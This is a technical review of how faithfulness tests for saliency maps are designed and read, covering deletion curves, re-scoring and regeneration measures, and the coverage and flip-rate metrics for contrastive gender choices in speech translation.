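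Random order is a low standard, however. The general instructions received 10% of the saliency and the fixed formatting around the prompt received 36%, much of it on an opening marker that carries no content. Deleting such a marker might disrupt almost any prediction, so part of the advantage over random order could have little to do with the question. The answers were also at most 16 tokens long, and Nguyen tested only Integrated Gradients. Because the test also included the model's own earlier words, it provides little evidence about maps that explain a whole answer by its prompt.

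### Re-scoring answers that depend on earlier steps

Holding earlier output fixed can make a deletion test misleading when a model reasons in steps. Suppose a prompt says there are three boxes of four apples and five loose apples. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 + 5 = 17". If a researcher deletes the sentence about the boxes but keeps the model's working, 17 may remain just as probable because the 12 is still in the context. The test would then make the boxes seem irrelevant to the answer.

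In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) criticize ordinary saliency methods for adding up only the prompt's direct influence on the words being explained and ignoring influence that passes through earlier generated words. Their method, CAGE, links every generated token to all the tokens before it. The weights of the links into each token are nonnegative and add up to one. CAGE then multiplies the weights along each path back to the prompt and adds up the products.

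For example, an answer might take 0.2 of its weight directly from sentence A of the prompt and 0.8 from an intermediate step. If that step takes 0.25 of its weight from A and 0.75 from sentence B, then A's total influence is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4 and B's is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, though an ordinary map would give B a weight of zero.

To test CAGE, Walker and Ewetz replaced the prompt's sentences with end-of-text markers one after another, starting with the most salient, and re-scored the original output after each replacement. They calculated the area under the resulting deletion curve and a related score called MAS. They did this for five attribution methods, each with and without the CAGE links.

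CAGE improved all 40 results on two sets of prompts, by 11% on average. One set contains questions that take several steps to answer, and the other contains requests to repeat some of the facts in a list. CAGE also improved all 40 results on school mathematics problems, by 16% on average.

Winning all 80 comparisons is good evidence that the links improve the order of deletion, but the evidence is weaker than the count suggests because the comparisons share prompts, models and underlying maps, and some of the wins are tiny. In one, the area fell from 0.185 to 0.184, while in another it fell from 0.305 to 0.230. All the comparisons use the probability of the original output, so they don't show what the models would have written without the deleted sentences.

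### Regenerating and scoring whole transcripts

Fucci and colleagues used regeneration to evaluate SPES, their masking method for speech. They considered an earlier test that added noise to the sounds marked for one word and checked whether that word changed while the others stayed the same. They rejected it because it treats the words as independent, which they are not in current speech models. Their own test therefore scores whole sentences:

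1. Combine the maps for the individual tokens into one map for the sentence.
2. Set the most salient 5% of the spectrogram to zero.
3. Let the model write a new transcript or translation.
4. Measure the accuracy of the new outputs over the entire test set.
5. Repeat with another 5% until nothing is left, and calculate the area under the curve.

Fucci and colleagues measured speech recognition accuracy by word error rate, which is the number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct version. A long invented passage can push the rate above 100%, so they capped it there. For translation, they used BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

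If a saliency map is faithful, the model should fail early in the deletion. Word error rate rises as the output gets worse, so a faithful map should give a large area under the deletion curve. BLEU falls instead, so with that metric a faithful map should give a small area.

| Method | English recognition, word error rate (higher is better) | English to German, BLEU (lower is better) | English to Spanish, BLEU (lower is better) |
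|---|---|---|---|
| SPES | 92.54 | 2.34 | 2.45 |
| Masking single points | 71.39 | 8.79 | 9.03 |
| Bubble Noise | 65.02 | 10.85 | 13.01 |

Masking single points is a simpler version of SPES that doesn't group the spectrogram into patches. Bubble Noise is an older method that covers the spectrogram with noise except in randomly placed ovals. Bubble Noise used 1,000 random masks per map in this comparison while SPES used 20,000, but SPES also did better when both used 1,000.

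SPES clearly finds sounds that these models depend on. On undamaged recordings, the recogniser had a word error rate of 10.8%. If the first 5% deletion had raised that to 100%, the area would have been about 97.8, so 92.54 is close to the maximum. The German system started with a BLEU score of 30.7, and a drop to zero at the first deletion would have given an area of about 0.8.

Word error rate and BLEU compare the new text with a correct transcript or a human translation, not with the model's original output. A deletion test that uses them therefore measures loss of accuracy, which can differ from change in behaviour. Suppose the human translation has *curioso* and the model wrote *curiosa*. If a map correctly identifies the sounds that led to the feminine form, deleting them could make the model write *curioso*. BLEU would then go up, and the test would count this against the map even though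 the map had identified the right sounds.

Errors like this have little effect on a BLEU score for a whole test set, so they are unlikely to change the overall ranking in the table. But they make the test unsuitable for judging a map of one disputed word. The sentence-level map, which combines the maps for all the words, has the same drawback.

### How much change counts as a change

Some methods need a yes-or-no answer to whether the output has changed. For example, to find the smallest part of a recording that is enough for a transcript, a program adds the most salient moments one by one and stops when the model's output matches the original. A match is obvious with a classifier, but with text somebody has to decide how different two sentences can be and still count as the same.

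Wu, Bell and Rajan (2023), in *Explanations for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tried two criteria for deciding whether a transcript has changed. The strict criterion counts any altered word as a change, which means any word error rate above zero against the original transcript. The looser criterion uses Sentence-BERT, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers (an embedding) intended to represent its meaning. The transcript has changed if the cosine similarity between its embedding and the original's is below 0.5. Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and equals 1 when the directions are identical.

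Wu and colleagues explain why tolerance is needed with an example in which a system transcribes a recording of "I'd like an apple" as "I like apple". The word error rate is 50%, because one of the four words is wrong and another is missing, yet many people would accept the transcript.

On 100 recordings, the choice of criterion had a large effect on the explanations. The strict criterion made them larger because the program had to keep adding sound until every word was right. With one method, called Causal, the explanations covered 92% of the recording on average, so they did little to narrow down which parts mattered.

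Explanations also appeared more consistent under the strict criterion. Wu and colleagues measured how much of an explanation for Google's speech recogniser reappeared in the explanations for two other systems. For Causal, the figures were 96% or more under the strict criterion and about 60% under the looser one. But any two selections that each cover 92% of a recording must share at least 91% of their contents. Wu and colleagues recognise that keeping explanations small conflicts with making them consistent.

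Neither criterion suits the choice between *curiosa* and *curioso*. The strict one would count the switch as a change, but it would count any other altered word the same way. The looser one would probably not count it, because the two translations differ by a single letter and mean nearly the same thing.

Fucci and colleagues avoided choosing such a threshold. They measured the size of a map by counting the features above each of a series of saliency levels and calculating the area under the curve of those counts. This method doesn't compare texts, so the result describes only how compact the map is, not whether the marked sounds are enough to reproduce the output.

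### Turning a text into a number

A deletion curve doesn't need a threshold, but it does need a number for each new text. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call a formula that supplies this number a scalarizer. Their system, MExGen, can use several:

| Scalarizer | What it measures | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| Log Prob | Average log-probability of the original tokens, given the altered input | Re-scoring |
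| Sim | Cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings | Regeneration |
| BERT | BERTScore, which compares the texts through embeddings of their individual words | Regeneration |
| BART | How probable a separate language model finds the original text after reading the new one | Regeneration |
| Log NLI | How likely it is that one text logically follows from the other, according to a model trained to judge this | Regeneration |

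All of these measures except Log Prob work with a commercial chatbot that returns only text. But they use a second model to score the chatbot's output, so the second model's mistakes affect the result.

MExGen uses a scalarizer both to build a map and to test it. On news summaries by the small model DistilBart, a map usually did best when the test used the scalarizer that had produced it. This is a reason to distrust tests that use the same scalarizer as the map, because they favor that map over maps built with other scalarizers.

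Maps built with Log Prob, however, did well under all three scalarizers that Monteiro Paes and colleagues used for testing, and they recommend it when probabilities are available. Among the text-only options, BERTScore approximated Log Prob most closely. Maps built with BERTScore even beat those from PartitionSHAP, an established method, when the test used log-probabilities, which is more convincing than a win on the scalarizer used to build the map.

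Monteiro Paes and colleagues also showed maps to 88 people who work with language models. Significantly more of them thought the BERTScore maps explained the summaries better than the Log Prob maps did. The paper suggests that having access only to a model's output text may sometimes involve no loss. The survey is weak support for this because it measured only how convincing the maps were, which the paper lists as a limitation.

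### Three measures of the same deletions

*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) applied both regeneration and re-scoring to the same maps. The study gave language models lists of facts about a person and asked for a short biography. Various methods then selected the facts that seemed responsible for one sentence of the biography.

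Rezaee and colleagues tested a selection of facts by combining the sufficiency and comprehensiveness tests. They measured how much of the target sentence survived when the model had only the selected facts, and subtracted how much survived when it had only the others. A larger difference indicates a better selection.

They had three measures of survival. Entailment is the probability, according to a separate model, that the new biography implies the target sentence and doesn't contradict it. Cosine similarity compares the target with the most similar sentence in the new biography. The remaining measure re-scores the target sentence and places its log-probability on a scale from 0, for an empty prompt, to 1, for the full prompt. The gaps for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B model were:

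| How the facts were selected | Entailment | Cosine similarity | Re-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESCI, the paper's own method | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| LIME, adapted to use only text | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Matching words in the facts and the sentence | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Llama's own explanation | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
| Random selection | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

The ranking of methods depends heavily on the measure. Simple word matching is far ahead under re-scoring but is behind ESCI under entailment. Llama's explanations of its own output look slightly useful under entailment and worse than useless under the other two measures.

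Rezaee and colleagues treat entailment as the gold standard. They argue that re-scoring unfairly favours methods that use token probabilities to build their maps. This objection is fair for some methods, but it can't explain the result for word matching, which doesn't use probabilities. They attribute that result to wording that the biographies copy from the facts, but if the model did copy those facts, word matching succeeded by finding them.

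Entailment handles omissions poorly. A new biography that omits the person's birthplace neither implies nor contradicts a sentence about it. The judging model has a neutral category for such cases, but Rezaee and colleagues leave that category out, so the formula treats an omission as some mixture of agreement and contradiction.

The gap also depends on how many facts a method selects. A map that selected the entire prompt would get a perfect 1 under re-scoring, since the full prompt scores 1 and an empty prompt scores 0. A fair comparison would give every method the same number of facts.

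### Allowing for chance

Rezaee and colleagues averaged their regeneration results over three runs to reduce the effect of random word choice. Rauba and colleagues measure this variation and use it as a baseline. They generate many answers to the original prompt and calculate how similar the answers are to one another. They then change one word of the prompt, generate many more answers and calculate how similar these are to the first set. They count only the difference between the two sets of similarities as an effect of the change.

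Suppose answers to the unchanged prompt have an average similarity of 0.85 to one another, and answers to the altered prompt have an average similarity of 0.80 to those originals. The better estimate of the alteration's effect is the difference, 0.05, and a statistical test can show whether that could be due to chance. Comparing a single pair of answers might suggest an effect of 0.20, because it doesn't account for how much answers to the unchanged prompt already vary.

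Rauba and colleagues replace words with close neighbours instead of deleting them, but the same comparison would work for deletion. It would take a lot of computation, because every point on a deletion curve would need its own set of answers. Researchers can also make the model always choose its most probable token. The model then gives the same answer whenever it gets the same prompt, but a trivial change to the prompt can still change which of two almost equally probable tokens it chooses, and so change the rest of the text.

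### One choice within a whole text

Re-scoring is more precise than regeneration. It registers changes in probability too small to alter the output, and it does not require anyone to judge whether two texts mean the same thing. But the model might have moved all the lost probability to a paraphrase. If "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" falls from 0.6 to 0.1 because "We suggest targeted radiation therapy" has become more probable, the patient gets the same advice. Regeneration would show that the advice is unchanged, if the similarity measure scores the two sentences as equivalent.

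Neither approach measures a contrast between two words. A fall in the probability of *curiosa* doesn't show which word has replaced it, and a classifier's deletion curve has the same limitation. A similarity score for the regenerated sentence could stay high even if the gender has switched, or drop sharply because of changes elsewhere while the gender stays the same.

*Can We Trust Explainable AI Methods on ASR?* (Wu, Bell and Rajan, 2023) tests how masking parts of a recording affects a single phoneme, or speech sound, in a speech recognition system's transcript. Wu, Bell and Rajan masked parts of the recording, ran the system again and aligned the new transcript with the original. They recorded a 1 if the phoneme they wanted to explain was still in its place and a 0 if it was not, regardless of any changes to the other phonemes.

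This separates one choice from the rest of the text, but a 0 can mean either that the phoneme disappeared or that another phoneme replaced it. For the translation, the same record would show that *curiosa* was gone, but not whether the model had written *curioso* instead.

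## How coverage and flip rate are calculated and read together

Conti and colleagues use two numbers together in *The Unheard Alternative* to measure a model's choice between two words in newly written text. Coverage is the share of cases in which the model still writes the target or the foil. The flip rate is the share of those cases in which it has switched to the foil.

Conti and colleagues adapted the flip rate from Chemmengath and colleagues, who calculate it over all inputs. That works for a two-class classifier because every output is either the target or the foil, so coverage is always 100%. A translation model may produce neither word, so Conti and colleagues count those cases separately.

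A case is one word in one translation, together with its foil. At each deletion level, a program searches the new translation for both words and records "target kept", "foil produced" or "neither".

If *T*, *F* and *N* are the numbers of cases with each result, then

Coverage = (T + F) / (T + F + N)

Flip rate = F / (T + F)

Overall switch rate = F / (T + F + N) = coverage × flip rate

The overall switch rate is the share of all cases that end in the foil. Before any deletion, every case is in the "target kept" group, so coverage is 100% and the other two rates are zero.

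The target is whatever the model wrote first, right or wrong, so a flip sometimes corrects a translation.

### Where coverage comes from

Coverage began as a measure of ordinary translation quality, without deletion. The word pairs come from MuST-SHE, a collection of TED talk excerpts that Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Gender in Danger?*. The collection now has 3,367 excerpts from 295 speakers, with translations into Spanish, French and Italian, according to the *MuST-SHE* page of FBK, the Italian research institute that maintains it.

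Linguists marked the words in each translation whose English equivalents don't show gender, and wrote a second version with those genders reversed. For a woman who says "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", the correct Italian is *Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai* and the reversed version is *Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai*. Each marked word and its reversed form can be used directly as a target-foil pair.

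Bentivogli and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of marked words that a system wrote in the correct form. Their direct speech translation system for Italian scored 43.3%. It wrote another 16.4% of the words in the wrong gender, and the remaining 40% or so did not appear in either form. A low score could therefore mean that the system often chose the wrong gender or often used different words.

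Gaido, Savoldi and colleagues (2020) separated the two possibilities in *Breeding Gender-aware Direct Speech Translation Systems*. If the correct translation has *stata* ("been", feminine), a system that writes the masculine *stato* has made a gender error, while one that writes a form of *andare* ("to go") has used a different verb. "Term coverage" is the share of marked words that the system writes in either gender, and "gender accuracy" is the share of those words that it writes in the correct gender. The Italian system above had a coverage of about 60% and a gender accuracy of about 73%.

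An experiment by Gaido and colleagues shows why separating coverage from gender accuracy is useful. They trained one model for female speakers and another for male speakers, and gender accuracy in Italian rose from 56% to 87%, while coverage rose only from 56% to 58%. The models chose the correct gender much more often but were only slightly more likely to use the expected words.

In the deletion test, coverage starts at 100% by design, because Conti and colleagues keep only the words that the model produces in one of the two marked forms from the intact recording. Without one of those forms, they would have no foil to compare with. On the intact French recordings, the same model's coverage in the older sense was only about 54%, so nearly half the marked words are left out of the test.

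Covered words differ from uncovered ones. Savoldi, Gaido and colleagues (2022) found in *Under the Morphosyntactic Lens* that their systems covered 74–81% of function words, such as articles and pronouns, but only 44–59% of content words. Coverage of verbs was as low as about 32%, partly because a translator can often choose a tense that doesn't show gender. A deletion test built on these pairs will include few of the words that a model tends to rephrase.

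### Comparing two maps over 100 cases

Suppose a researcher tests two kinds of saliency map on the same 100 cases, at the same deletion level, and gets these results:

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Target kept | 12 | 2 |
| Foil produced | 28 | 8 |
| Neither | 60 | 90 |
| Coverage | 40% | 10% |
| Flip rate | 28/40 = 70% | 8/10 = 80% |
| 95% interval for the flip rate | 55–82% | 49–94% |
| Overall switch rate | 28% | 8% |
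| 95% interval for the overall switch rate | 20–37% | 4–15% |

Map A produced the foil three and a half times as often as map B. Map B has the higher flip rate only because 90 of its cases are excluded from the denominator. A map could even score a flip rate of 100% if its deletions destroyed 99 of 100 translations and the remaining one contained the foil.

The flip rate of map B is also much less certain. The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals, which work reasonably well for small samples. For an observed rate *p* among *n* cases, the limits are

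[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Here *n* is 40 for map A's flip rate and 10 for map B's. The interval for map B contains the whole of map A's, so the data don't show that B has the higher underlying flip rate. If just one of B's eight foils had been a target, the two maps would have tied at 70%. The overall switch rates both use *n* = 100, and their intervals don't overlap.

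The overall switch rate has a direct precedent in the "coverage-weighted accuracy" used by Piergentili, Savoldi and colleagues (2024) in *Enhancing Gender-Inclusive Machine Translation with Neomorphemes and Large Language Models*. They tested whether models could translate into Italian with new gender-neutral word endings. They compared systems by coverage multiplied by accuracy, because a high accuracy may rest on a very small set of matched words.

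The product shouldn't replace the two rates, though. Suppose a third map leaves 95 cases covered, of which 28 have the foil. Its overall switch rate is 28%, the same as map A's, but its flip rate is only 29%. Both words were lost in 60 translations with map A, but in only five with the third map. A researcher who wants a map of the gender choice alone would have good reason to prefer the third map, even though most of the choices stayed the same.

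### The four combinations

A faithful contrastive map should produce **high coverage and a high flip rate**. The model still translates the word but changes its gender, so the deletion seems to have removed something that favoured the target over the foil. The main rival explanation is that the model writes the foil by default when it lacks information.

High coverage and a low flip rate mean that the deletion hardly affected the model's choice of gender. The map may have marked the wrong sounds, it may have marked the right ones while the same cue remained elsewhere in the recording, or the model may have chosen the gender without relying on the audio. Deleting more of the recording can help test the second possibility, since a repeated cue should eventually disappear.

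**Low coverage and a high flip rate**, as with map B, are hard to interpret. The map may include the sounds that determine gender along with many that the model needs to translate the word at all. That would be a reasonable result for a map meant to explain why the model produced *curiosa*, but not for one meant to explain why it produced *curiosa* rather than *curioso*.

**Low coverage and a low flip rate** give no evidence that the map highlights anything specific to the contrast. After the deletion, the model usually writes neither word, and when it does write one, that word tends to be the target.

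Whether coverage is high or low depends on how much of the input is masked. Coverage of 40% would be poor after masking 1% of the spectrogram and might be impressive after masking 20%. The fairest comparison is with another map, or with random deletion, at the same masking level.

### Covered cases are a selected group

The flip rate describes only the cases that survive the deletion, and different maps leave different survivors. This can create a difference between two equally good maps. Suppose that, whichever map is used, 80% of the surviving adjectives switch gender but only 40% of the surviving nouns do:

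| | Adjectives covered | Nouns covered | Foils produced | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map D | 30 | 10 | 24 + 4 = 28 | 70% |
| Map E | 10 | 30 | 8 + 12 = 20 | 50% |

Both maps have the same coverage and the same flip rate for each kind of word, so the 20-point gap comes entirely from the mix of words that survived.

Real models are more accurate on some kinds of words than on others. On intact recordings, one of Savoldi and colleagues' Italian systems wrote the correct feminine form for 62% of the descriptive adjectives it covered but only 29% of the nouns. Savoldi and colleagues suggest this may be partly because many of the nouns are names of professions. These figures are accuracies rather than flip rates, but they make it plausible that some words switch more easily than others.

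Selection can also distort the curve for a single map. Map A has 12 targets and 28 foils. If the next deletion step destroyed ten of the translations that had kept the target and changed nothing else, the flip rate would rise from 70% to 93% (28/30), while the overall switch rate would stay at 28%.

One remedy is to compare the maps only on cases that both leave covered. This makes the groups identical, but they can be very small. For maps A and B, at most ten cases would remain. The result would also apply only to words that survive both deletions. The overall switch rate avoids changing groups because it always divides by the full set of cases, but it counts every uncovered case as one that did not switch.

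### What happens in the uncovered cases

The program sometimes misses a gender flip. If the model replaces the feminine *curiosa* with *interessato*, a masculine word for "interested", the gender has flipped, but the program records "neither", as it does for nonsense.

*Gender Lost In Translation* (2023) similarly groups translations by whether they contain the correct form, the wrong form or neither. In its example, a French translation of "I felt alienated, intimidated, and judged", the model translated "judged" as *condamnée* ("condemned"), which belongs in the "neither" group even though its ending is clearly feminine.

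Such cases are common in ordinary translation. When Gaido and colleagues inspected the output of three systems by hand, only about a third of the uncovered words were mistranslations. In the other cases, the output was fluent and kept the meaning, often with a synonym or a construction that didn't need a gender. For example, "I was elected" became *Fui selezionata* ("I was selected") instead of *Sono stata eletta*. Savoldi and colleagues sorted more than 5,000 uncovered words and also found many acceptable alternatives, including a considerable number that were gender-neutral.

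Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025), in *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, checked whether leaving out the words that string matching misses biases the results. They examined the uncovered Italian output of three models and found that 43–65% of it contained a word whose gender they could judge. Adding these words raised coverage substantially, in one case from 55% to 72%, but changed gender accuracy by less than three points. They conclude that the trends from string matching are broadly reliable.

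This is more reassuring for ordinary translation than for deletion tests. The added words made up only about a fifth of each enlarged group, so a three-point change in the total can reflect a difference of ten points or more between the added words and the others. The recordings were also intact, whereas masking could produce more nonsense, synonyms or neutral phrases, in proportions that differ between maps.

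In the 100-case example, the true flip rate depends on how many of the uncovered outputs contain a hidden switch. It could be anywhere from 28% (if none do) to 88% (if all do) for map A, and from 8% to 98% for map B. Neither extreme is likely, but the ranges overlap, so string matching alone can't guarantee the ranking. Low coverage suggests general damage, but someone has to read the translations to confirm it.

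High coverage doesn't prove that a translation is intact. The program looks for one word, so *curioso* in the middle of a garbled sentence still counts as covered. Piergentili and colleagues had a similar problem. Their coverage and accuracy scores didn't include errors where models put the new endings on words that shouldn't have them, such as the Italian for "table", so they counted those errors separately.

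### Finding the wrong word

String matching can also find the right word in the wrong place. An Italian translation of "My sister was curious, and so was I" might use *curiosa* for the sister and *curioso* for a male speaker. A program that searches the whole sentence will find both the foil and the target, so it needs a rule for which one counts. If the deletion removes the speaker's adjective but leaves the sister's, the program may report a switch that never happened.

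Articles are the worst source of false matches because they are so frequent. If the model first wrote *una* before a noun for the speaker, any later *un* before "book" or "film" could be mistaken for the foil. Conti and colleagues therefore exclude articles from both studies, but repeated nouns and adjectives can still cause false matches. Bentivogli and colleagues limit each marked word to one match, which stops a system from earning extra credit for repeating it but doesn't establish that the match refers to the right person.

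A more careful program would align the new translation with the original and check only the corresponding position. This works well when the two translations are similar, but after heavy deletion they may have little in common, and the alignment becomes unreliable.

### What a full report would contain

The most useful report would plot coverage, flip rate and the overall switch rate at every deletion level, with the number of cases in each of the three groups. The counts matter most towards the end of the curve, where few cases may be covered. Each case accounts for ten percentage points of the flip rate when ten are covered, and fifty when only two are. At zero coverage, the flip rate is undefined. Conti and colleagues found that their flip-rate curves became erratic at high deletion levels, so they concentrate on the first 20% of deletion.

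Counts also let readers judge how precise the results are. For translation into French with the same model, *The Unheard Alternative* reports 975 words after filtering, while *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, by Conti and colleagues, reports 355, although the two papers describe very similar filters. With map A's coverage of 40% and flip rate of 70%, the confidence interval for the flip rate would be about 65–74% with 975 words and 62–77% with 355.

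These intervals must describe variation between cases, not between points on a curve. In a comparison of three ways to calculate word probabilities, Conti and colleagues ran t-tests that treated each deletion level as a separate observation. Neighbouring levels use the same recordings with slightly different amounts of masking, so they are far from independent. Testing every half per cent instead of every per cent would double the number of observations without adding any speakers, and could make a trivial difference statistically significant. The small p-values are therefore weak evidence that the differences would recur with new recordings.

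Even separate words may not be independent cases, because the words in a phrase such as *classica studentessa asiatica* normally switch gender together. Savoldi and colleagues found almost no phrases in which a system mixed the genders. A Wilson interval that counts such a phrase as three cases will usually be too narrow. A better method is to draw whole recordings at random, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original, and then recalculate the rates. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives an interval that accounts for the links between words. If the data contain several recordings of the same speaker, it is safer to draw speakers instead.

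When two maps are tested on the same cases, the report should also include the number of cases where only the first map produced the foil and the number where only the second did. This compares the maps more directly than checking whether their intervals overlap.

The deletion level also needs to be explicit. *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* reports that masking between 1% and 20% of the spectrogram flips 37–47% of examples, depending on the model and language, but does not report the corresponding coverage. If an example counts when it flips anywhere in that range, the figure can be higher than the overall switch rate at any single level. For example, one translation might contain the foil at 5% and nonsense at 10%, while another contains the foil only at 10%. Both would count as flips, although only one contains the foil at each level.

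Finally, someone should sort a random sample of each map's uncovered translations into switched synonyms, unswitched synonyms, neutral wordings and errors, without knowing which map produced which translation. The sample should come from the damaged recordings, at the deletion level used for the main comparison.

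## The speech translation experiment

*The Unheard Alternative* uses coverage and flip rate to compare formulas for contrastive saliency maps. To explain why a model wrote *curiosa* rather than *curioso*, Conti and colleagues wanted a map that marks only the sounds behind the choice of gender. The formula that researchers usually use for text gave maps almost identical to non-contrastive ones. Deleting the regions those maps marked usually made the model write neither word. With another formula, the model still wrote one of the two words much more often after deletion. When it did, most words that had been feminine became masculine.

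The test words come from MuST-SHE. They refer to the speaker and appear in translations from English into French, Spanish and Italian. The gender labels are based on how the speakers describe themselves in public profiles.

Conti and colleagues used five models. The main one is a Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with 72 million parameters. It translates English speech into eight languages and was trained on MuST-C, a collection of translated TED talks. The other four are Conformers, whose encoders add filters for local patterns in the sound. Three smaller Conformers were trained on the same talks, and each translates into one language. The larger one, with 133 million parameters, translates only into Spanish and was also trained on several other speech collections.

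On undamaged recordings, the models differ greatly in how often they get the speaker's gender right. The percentages are shares of the covered words:

| Model | Languages | Correct for women | Correct for men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | French, Italian, Spanish | 77–81% | 91–94% |
| Smaller Conformers | French, Italian, Spanish | 39–50% | 72–77% |
| Larger Conformer | Spanish | 53% | 70% |

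The smaller Conformers translate better overall than the Transformer, but they put at least half of the women's words in the masculine. Conti and colleagues chose the Transformer as the main model partly for its accuracy on gender.

The maps follow the SPES recipe, with 20,000 random maskings and three levels of fineness (2,000, 2,500 and 3,000 patches). Conti and colleagues made two main changes, calculating probabilities for whole words instead of single tokens and using a different measure of disturbance. SPES compares the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary before and after masking, so a rise in the probability of either *interessata* or *curioso* would count as a disturbance. A contrastive map needs a measure that depends only on the target and the foil.

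When Fucci and colleagues replaced the vocabulary-wide measure with the fall in the probability of the chosen token, their deletion results got worse. The area dropped from 92.54 to 87.44 in English speech recognition (higher is better) and rose from 2.34 to 4.76 in translation into German (lower is better). Conti and colleagues use this simpler measure for their ordinary maps, so better ordinary maps are possible. The comparison between formulas is still fair because every other step is the same.

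### The three scorers

Conti and colleagues call the formulas scorers. If *p* is a word's probability on the full recording and *p̃* its probability on a masked one, with *t* for the target and *f* for the foil, the scorers are:

Base = p(t) − p̃(t)

Difference = [p(t) − p̃(t)] − [p(f) − p̃(f)]

Relative = p(t) / [p(t) + p(f)] − p̃(t) / [p̃(t) + p̃(f)]

The base scorer gives an ordinary map. The difference scorer is Yin and Neubig's formula from the "barking" and "crying" example. The relative scorer measures how much masking reduces the target's share of the two words' combined probability.

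Suppose the model gives *curiosa* a probability of 0.9 and *curioso* 0.001. Three invented masks could have these effects:

| Effect of the mask | p̃(t) | p̃(f) | Base | Difference | Relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | 0.09 | 0.0001 | 0.810 | 0.809 | 0 |
| Shift towards the foil | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.599 | 0.332 |
| Collapse of both words | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.900 | 0.899 | 0.499 |

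A mask that does general damage makes both words ten times less probable. The difference scorer gives this mask 0.809, compared with 0.599 for the mask that moves the model towards *curioso*. The foil's probability was only 0.001 to begin with, so subtracting its drop hardly changes the score. A map built this way will favour the sounds the model needs to recognise "curious" over those that influence the gender.

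When the target is far more probable than the foil, the difference scorer nearly matches the base scorer only if the foil also remains improbable after masking. Conti and colleagues state the result without this condition on the foil. The two scores differ by *p̃*(*f*) − *p*(*f*), the amount by which masking raises the foil's probability. In the shift example this is 0.299, even though the target started 900 times more probable than the foil. The condition may often hold when a program hides half the recording at random, since many of those masks probably ruin the word without favouring the other gender.

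### Why equal damage scores zero

The relative scorer depends only on the ratio between the two probabilities. Let *L* be the log-odds, here the logarithm of the target's probability divided by the foil's. The logistic function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and applying it to *L* gives the target's share:

L = log [p(t) / p(f)]

σ(L) = 1 / (1 + e^(−L)) = 1 / [1 + p(f)/p(t)] = p(t) / [p(t) + p(f)]

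Relative = σ(L) − σ(L̃)

*L̃* is the log-odds on the masked recording. If a mask multiplies both probabilities by the same factor, the factor cancels in the ratio, so *L̃* equals *L* and the score is zero, however small the factor.

The logistic function is steep near zero and flat at both ends, so masks differ in how much they contribute to the map. Suppose a mask leaves the probability of *curiosa* at 0.9 and raises that of *curioso* from 0.001 to 0.009. The ratio of target to foil falls from 900:1 to 100:1, but the target's share only falls from 0.999 to 0.990, for a score of 0.009. A mask that makes the two words equally likely scores 0.499. The map therefore depends mostly on masks that bring the foil's probability close to the target's, which is sensible if the purpose is to predict a switch. However, weak evidence about gender may hardly appear on the map when the model is very confident.

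The collapse in the table shows a more serious problem. Both words' probabilities fall to one in a million, so the model will almost certainly write something else. But the two words are now equally probable, so the target's share drops to one half and the relative score is 0.499, higher than the 0.332 for the mask that gave *curioso* a realistic chance. The exact score is also close to arbitrary. It would have been 0.090 if the collapse had left *curiosa* at 0.000001 and *curioso* at 0.0000001, and 0.908 if those two values were exchanged.

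Coverage catches this error because it reflects the very quantity that the relative scorer leaves out. Write *c* for the combined probability of the two words and *s* for the target's share of it. The target's probability is then *cs*, the foil's is *c*(1 − *s*), and the scorers become:

Base = cs − c̃s̃

Difference = c(2s − 1) − c̃(2s̃ − 1)

Relative = s − s̃

In the collapse, *c* falls from 0.901 to 0.000002, but the relative score doesn't include *c*. When a program deletes the marked regions and the model translates again, a collapse like this leaves neither word in the new translation. Coverage therefore falls, but the flip rate alone would not reveal the problem.

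The decomposition also shows that the flip rate is a favorable test for the relative scorer. The flip rate is the proportion of foils among covered cases, much as 1 − *s* is the foil's proportion of the combined probability. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that a map usually does best on the measure that produced it, and something similar could happen here. This effect is less likely to explain a good result on coverage, because the relative scorer does not reward keeping *c* high.

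### Where the difference scorer came from

Yin and Neubig designed their formula for language models that predict the next word and evaluated it in other ways. One experiment used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, where only one sentence is grammatical, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". The evidence for "herself" is "Katherine", so a good contrastive map should rank that word near the top. Yin and Neubig took the reciprocal of the first relevant word's rank (1 for first place, 0.5 for second) and averaged the results. For GPT-2, the average was 0.58 for random scores, 0.61 for ordinary erasure and 0.65 for contrastive erasure. For GPT-Neo, a similar model, contrastive erasure raised the average from 0.64 to 0.71.

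They also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had favoured. The students were right 61.4% of the time without a map, 63.1% with an ordinary erasure map and 64.6% with a contrastive one. The gain in accuracy was small, but the students found 65% of the contrastive maps useful, compared with 47% of the ordinary ones.

The grammar test compares a map with the words people expect to matter, and the user study measures whether a map helps someone guess the output. Neither experiment tests the maps by deleting the marked words, so neither would necessarily have exposed the weakness that Conti and colleagues found. The results do show that subtracting the foil's score can be useful for some models and word pairs.

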